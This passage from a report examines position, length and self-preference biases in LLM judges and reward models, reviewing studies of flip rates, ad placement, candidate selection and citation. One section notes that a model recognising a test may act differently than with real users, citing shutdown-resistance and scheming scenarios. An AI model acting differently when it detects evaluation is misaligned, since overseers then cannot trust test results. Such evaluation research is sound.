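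A ranking can include several of these terms at once. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fit GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench with a statistical model that has terms for order, length and whether the judged model comes from the judge's own developer. The length effect was 0.163 per standard deviation, which raises an even chance of winning to 54%. The order effect was −0.165, favouring the second answer. The paper treats this effect as confirmed, but the printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. A minus sign is probably missing from the upper limit, because the estimate would lie in the middle of the interval if that limit were −0.076.

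The estimated preference for the judge's own family was larger, at 0.411, but the paper gives no interval for it. If GPT-4 was the only judge, this term, like a fixed length, may reflect quality rather than bias, because a model's developer never changes and GPT-4's relatives may be better. The corrected ranking reversed about one in ten pairs of models, but Katoch and colleagues did not test whether it matched human opinion more closely.

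### Length in reward models

Correcting a leaderboard for length doesn't change the models on it. Length bias in a reward model has a more lasting effect, because the model trained with it learns to write longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell furthest after the length correction were open models trained with human feedback. This is consistent with their developers having exploited the benchmark's length bias, but doesn't prove that they did.

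Shen and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict an answer's length and its reward at the same time. They aimed to separate the two so that the reward would not correlate with length. Park and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

A simpler version with the same aim subtracts a penalty for each word:

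r′ = r − αL, with α = Cov(r, L) / Var(L),

where r is the original reward and L is the length. This makes r′ uncorrelated with length, but it overcorrects in the same way as the rankings above. Suppose the reward rises by 0.4 for every 100 extra words, half of it because longer answers contain more useful information and half because the reward model likes length. An answer with 200 more words of typical usefulness deserves 0.4 more than a short one. It gets 0.8 more before the correction and nothing extra afterwards, so the model in training no longer has a reason to add the useful information. A smaller penalty would keep some of that incentive, but the developer can't choose the right size without knowing how much of the relationship comes from quality.

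Removing the advantage of length could also push the model towards other features that the reward model scores highly, such as headings or a cheerful tone. One bias can grow as another shrinks, as happened with the judges that became less sensitive to markdown but more sensitive to length. A developer should therefore measure several biases after each correction, using pairs of answers with the same content, and check whether the model's answers improve. Another LLM judge's preferences aren't enough for that check, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that such preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

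## Do current models still show the bias, and what do their developers report?

Most judge models tested in 2026 still change some verdicts when the two answers they are comparing swap positions. How often this happens, and which position benefits, depends heavily on the task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the judge most sensitive to order in one test and among the least sensitive in another.

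### Two versions of one story

In April, Lech Mazur (2026) released a benchmark in which a judge model compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The judge may decline to pick a winner. Among the pairs where it did pick one, the median model changed its choice on 45% when the order was reversed. GPT-5.4, in its "high" setting, had the worst rate, at 66%.

A flip rate of 66% is above the 50% maximum that noise alone can produce. The median flip rate of 45% is below that limit, but judges also favored the version shown first, which won 63% of the time on average across the models. If that figure covers the same pairs, the share of pairs on which judges picked the first slot both times was 26 percentage points larger than the share on which they picked the second slot both times.

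Many judges also rated the version shown first higher, by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, though Mistral Large 3 tended to favor the second. Some models often changed their choice when the order was swapped but showed little overall preference for either position.

A model can also get a low flip rate by declining to choose. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, 20%, but its coverage was only 55%. If coverage means the share of pairs with a decisive verdict in both orders, the model picked the same winner both times on about 44% of all pairs. A model that always chose and flipped at the median rate would do so on 55% of pairs. Mazur considers ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the cleanest models with good coverage.

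This test is hard because the two versions are so similar that neither may be better, though a judge could still decline to choose or pick the same version twice. Mazur built the benchmark because GPT-5.4 kept favouring a position in his own everyday comparisons, which makes GPT-5.4's last place less surprising.

### One answer with the advertisement in different places

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used pairs that differed even less in content. They made four versions of each of 258 chatbot conversations, placing a short advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with small changes in wording to make it fit. This gives six pairs per conversation. Each pair appeared once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark.

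Eight judge models compared every pair in both orders. They answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which was better overall, and could declare a tie. The swap error, the share of verdicts in which a judge's preference between the two versions changed when their order was reversed, averaged 31.4%. It includes changes from a win to a tie, so it isn't directly comparable with Mazur's flip rate.

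The table gives each judge's swap error, averaged over all six questions. The other columns show how often the judge chose the first version on the overall-preference question, excluding ties.

| Judge | Swap error | First version chosen, ad marked | First version chosen, ad unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 24.4% | 47.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 26.1% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
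| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.9% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 31.0% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 36.7% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 36.7% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.1% | 35.7% | 36.9% |

Ai and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a term for presentation order. On overall preference, six judges tended to favour the version shown second, and Llama the version shown first. GPT-5.4 had no clear lean on overall preference, but it did on some other questions. For Gemini, the estimated order term was −0.87 when the advertisement was marked. With a term of that size, the version shown first would win only about 30% of Gemini's decisive verdicts between two placements that it would otherwise have scored equally.

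The same figures show that similar judges can differ in whether their flips favor one position. On overall preference with marked advertisements, Gemini's swap error was 28%. Its low share of choices for the version shown first implies that nearly all of those flips favored the version shown second, if placements were balanced between the slots. GPT-5.4's swap error on the same question was 13%, and its flips split about evenly between the two positions.

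Swap error depended as much on the question as on the judge. With marked advertisements, GPT-5.4's swap error was 12.7% when asked which version read more smoothly and 51.6% when asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click. The average across all eight judges was 22% for which advertisement was easier to notice and 42% for clicking. Models have no history of clicking on advertisements, so they may have had little basis for answering the clicking question.

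As a group, the human annotators had almost no preference for either side. They saw the versions in random order and chose the one on the left 50.8% of the time with marked advertisements and 50.9% without. These averages don't show how often one person would choose a different version if the positions were swapped.

Correcting for order wouldn't make the judges agree with people. With marked advertisements, Claude's fitted score for placement at the end was 0.85 and the human score was 0.36, where 0.25 means no preference. Voting can't cancel a preference that most of the judges share, and a vote among all eight matched the human verdicts on 47.9% of comparisons with marked advertisements and 50.4% without, about the same as the best single judge.

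Training on human verdicts worked better. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, at first strongly favoured Version B. With marked advertisements, it agreed with people on 78% of the comparisons in which they preferred B and on 20% of those in which they preferred A. Ai and colleagues trained it on pairs of better and worse verdicts and added copies with the two versions swapped. Afterwards the figures were 67% and 49%, so the bias towards B was much smaller but had not disappeared. Its accuracy, counting ties, rose from 40.3% to 50.5%, above all eight larger judges.

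### Three judges on the same summaries

*BayesJudge* also compares three judges that chose between news summaries from SummEval. The judges ran at temperature zero and could declare ties. The table gives the number of pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the summaries. The last column counts the changes in which the judge did not choose the same slot both times.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other |
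|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

All three judges evaluated the same comparisons, and order influenced Claude Haiku 4.5 more than six times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, the model almost always favored the second slot.

The statistical model in *BayesJudge* estimates this lean with an order term, as DIAL does. If θ is the strength of the preference for one summary over the other and β is the preference for the first slot, then in the order that puts that summary first,

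log-odds of choosing it = 2θ + 2β.

The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If two summaries were equally good (θ = 0), the first one would win about 1% of Claude Haiku's decisive verdicts, 24% of GPT-4o-mini's and 45% of DeepSeek's.

The paper calls DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively insensitive to position. That is fair relative to the other two judges, but its changes split 68 to 38, and a split that uneven would occur only about once in 200 tests if they were equally likely to go either way. The paper also suggests that combining judges with different biases lets their effects cancel. These three judges all favour the second slot, so combining them would reduce Claude Haiku's bias but not cancel it.

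DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the steadiest judge in this study, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest swap error in the other study's test with advertisements. The two studies have no judge in common, so the difference could come from the models or from the tasks.

### Why identical answers revealed almost no bias

Soumik, by contrast, found almost no position bias in five older judge models and attributed this to better instruction training. However, the test used identical answers and allowed ties.

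The option to declare a tie doesn't explain the difference by itself, because the judges in the other tests could also avoid picking a winner. Whether they do so matters more. A judge can easily recognise two identical texts as a tie, but it usually picks one when the texts differ even slightly. In the test with advertisements, both versions contained the same answer and nearly the same advertisement, yet GPT-5.4 declared a tie in at most 0.6% of overall-preference comparisons, and no judge did so in more than 4.4%.

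In one of its six questions, *LLMAdBench* asked judges which version better preserved the usefulness of the original answer. The answer was the same in both versions, so a tie was often reasonable. With unmarked advertisements, Gemini declared a tie on 91% of comparisons and had a swap error of 12%, while Claude declared a tie on 56% and had a swap error of 41%. A judge that declares a tie about half the time has many chances to switch between a tie and a win.

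A test with identical answers therefore gives close to a lower limit on position bias, while Mazur's test with edited stories gives close to an upper limit. Most real comparisons fall between the two, so how much order affects a ranking depends on how close the competing answers are.

### How much do flips on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that flips mostly affect close pairs and do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the gap between the texts' scores. With a gap of 0.2, the better text should win 55% of the time, so a wrong verdict is weak evidence about either text. With a gap of 3, it should win 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict strongly suggests that the judge made a mistake.

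The argument was first tested in a simulation. All the simulated judges agreed with a human verdict on 60% of pairs, but some spread their errors evenly across pairs and others made more of them on pairs with a large gap. The rankings became much less accurate as more of the errors fell on those pairs.

They then tested six small models as judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for how easy they were to understand, and on 200 student essays graded from 1 to 6. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The table gives its consistency on the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings, then on the quarter with the largest. The "first" columns give the share of flips in which the model favored whichever text came first. The correlations compare the model's final ranking with the human ranking.

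| Judge | School texts: close, far | First | Correlation | Essays: close, far | First | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72%, 90% | 61% | 0.691 | 74%, 85% | 21% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66%, 96% | 97% | 0.825 | 62%, 84% | 3% | 0.674 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70%, 92% | 89% | 0.755 | 65%, 94% | 2% | 0.726 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73%, 97% | 89% | 0.788 | 77%, 94% | 2% | 0.690 |
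| Gemma-3-4B | 9%, 46% | 100% | 0.676 | 19%, 53% | 100% | 0.668 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57%, 96% | 99% | 0.830 | 78%, 95% | 86% | 0.735 |

Every judge flipped its verdict more often on close pairs than on far pairs. Over the 12 results, consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with only 0.25 for close pairs. For all pairs together the correlation was 0.56, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

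These correlations are imprecise because they come from only six judges, each tested twice. The strong result for far pairs is also partly expected, since a judge that detects the same large differences as people will choose the better text in both orders. Consistency on those pairs is therefore close to a measure of accuracy.

The most striking case is Gemma-3-4B, which gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the pairs of school texts and on the rest chose whichever text came first. Its ranking was still almost as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. But Brocai and Becker ran every pair in both orders, so each flip amounted to a tie and only the consistent verdicts separated the texts. If each pair were run in only one order, Gemma would choose the first text about 89% of the time, and if some texts came first more often than others, the ranking would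 largely reflect that.

The direction of the bias changed between tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's flips favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts, but only 3% of the time on the essays. The other small GPT model and both Ministral models also reversed direction. A correction that subtracts a fixed preference can therefore make the bias worse. For example, subtracting the preference GPT-5.4-mini showed on the school texts from its essay results would strengthen its lean towards the second text.

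Brocai and Becker also looked for contradictions among three texts, as SAGE does, but found no complete cycle of wins. In most of the contradictions, the judge rated X tied with Y and Y tied with Z, but preferred X to Z. This can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

The conclusion that flips do little harm applies to rankings of items that vary widely in quality. Both datasets are educational, and a leaderboard of the best current models consists largely of close pairs, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge. The conclusion also applies less well when each verdict counts separately, as in a decision about a person.

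### Choosing between people

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between two candidates in 24 scenarios. Being selected helped the candidate in half the scenarios (such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant) and harmed the candidate in the rest (such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest). Rozado mainly aimed to test for gender and ethnic bias, so each pair of files appeared twice, with the demographic labels swapped.

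When being selected was a benefit, most models favoured the candidate listed first. The Manhattan Institute (2026), the think tank that published the report, says in a press release that these candidates were "considerably more likely" to be chosen. Women also had an advantage in these scenarios, with 56.4% of the selections, which fell to 54.1% when the explicit gender field was removed. Rozado recommends hiding gender and ethnicity, but there is no reason to expect this to affect the advantage of being listed first.

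In Rozado's related study of hiring, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, most models strongly favoured the CV that came first. When Rozado replaced the applicants' names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", several models also slightly favoured the applicant labelled "Candidate A".

An employer who shuffled the files would make the process fair on average, but each applicant would still gain or lose by chance. If the software listed applicants alphabetically, the same people would have the advantage every time. Running both orders would at least show which decisions depended on the order, and a person could then review those decisions.

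### Choosing which sources to cite

Raw records can also make an order effect look larger than it is. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Sriram Selvam and Anneswa Ghosh studied which web pages a search agent based on GPT-5.4 cites. Each search returned five pages. The agent cited 85.1% of first-place pages and 42.8% of fifth-place pages, according to Search Engine Journal. But search services tend to put the most relevant pages first, so this gap combines the effects of position and quality.

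To separate the two, Selvam and Ghosh looked for pages from the same search that supported the same fact. They found 113 such pairs, and people who later checked them without seeing the results confirmed 103. They then replayed each saved conversation four times, letting the model rewrite only its final answer. The replays varied the order of the two pages and whether the text of one page appeared as plain paragraphs or with headings, lists or a table. The researchers turned off live search and replaced the numbered source labels with arbitrary identifiers, so the model could infer rank only from the order of the list. Before each run, software compared the altered conversation with the original to check that nothing else had changed.

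Moving a page to the higher place in its pair raised its chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This figure can be compared only roughly with the earlier 42.3 points, which covers the whole distance from first to fifth place, because the pages in a pair could be closer together. A follow-up with 56 pairs, in which only the order changed, gave an estimate of 0.0 points (95% interval −5.4 to +5.4), which makes a large effect of order between matched pages unlikely.

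GPT-5.4 may have done so much better here than with Mazur's stories partly because the agent didn't have to reject one page to cite the other. Its answers contained a median of 29 citation markers for six documents. Noise was also larger than the estimated order effect. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated 120 runs with identical inputs, the decision to cite the page changed in 15% of them.

### Telling a test from a real conversation

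Safety researchers sometimes use judges to check whether their tests look realistic, since a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a real user. The judge compares a transcript from a test with one from a real conversation and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the test transcript.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Achu Menon compared ten test transcripts with ten real ones, three times in each order. Half of the test transcripts came from a scenario about resisting shutdown and half from one about scheming. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the win rate was 30 to 43 points higher when the test transcript came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 7 to 9 points higher. Sonnet described the same transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and as genuine research work when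 it came second.

The answer format may have contributed. The prompt asked the judge to list the transcripts from least to most realistic, so a judge that listed them in the order it read them would rate the second as more realistic. Asking for the list from most to least realistic would test this.

Comparing each pair of transcripts in both orders did not make the win rate trustworthy. When the same judges scored each transcript alone, no test transcript had a higher average than any real one, so the expected win rate was zero. In direct comparisons, the test transcripts still won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus. Seeing two transcripts together evidently made the judges less certain, and swapping their order can't remove that effect.

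### What the developers publish

Most public swap-test figures for the 2026 models come from outsiders, such as Mazur and university groups. Comparable figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek are hard to find, so buyers have no developer's result to compare with the 66% for GPT-5.4. Developers may be working on the problem in training without publishing the results. Some of the tested models already have successors, which could behave differently.

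Meta gave more detail in its 2024 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Its researchers tested their pre-trained models on MMLU. They replaced the letters A to D with numbers, common symbols and rare characters, reordered the options by fixed rules, varied which letters were correct in the solved examples, and tried five versions of the prompt. The paper describes the models as robust to these changes, especially the largest, which has 405 billion parameters.

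Those tests compared accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. They also covered the models before post-training, so they don't describe the chat versions most people use. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of those chat versions, dropped five points on Gupta and colleagues' stricter measure, as described earlier.

NVIDIA's *SCORE* (2025), a framework for testing robustness, measures both accuracy and consistency. It moves the correct answer to every position, and separate tests use ten versions of the prompt and repeat questions with random sampling. Its consistency rate is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. A question with ten options has ten runs, which form 45 pairs. If a model gives one answer nine times and a different answer once, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so its consistency is 80%. The formula that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use, based on the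 most common answer, would give 90% for the same runs.

Randomising the order of options in a test doesn't make a model insensitive to order. OpenAI's public testing code, simple-evals, shuffles the options of each GPQA question. Like any single shuffle, this makes the total score fairer but doesn't show how many answers would change in another order. Having a grader compare two answers in both orders likewise leaves the grader as biased as before. To show that a model ignores order, a developer would have to publish a flip rate (the share of answers that change when the order does), preferably for several tasks, because a model's preference for a position can reverse from one task to the next.

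Research papers describe training in more detail than product documents do, but developers may not use the same methods for commercial models. Meta, for example, trained its J1 judges on pairs of responses in both orders, yet in one test their verdicts still changed on more than a quarter of the pairs when the order was swapped.
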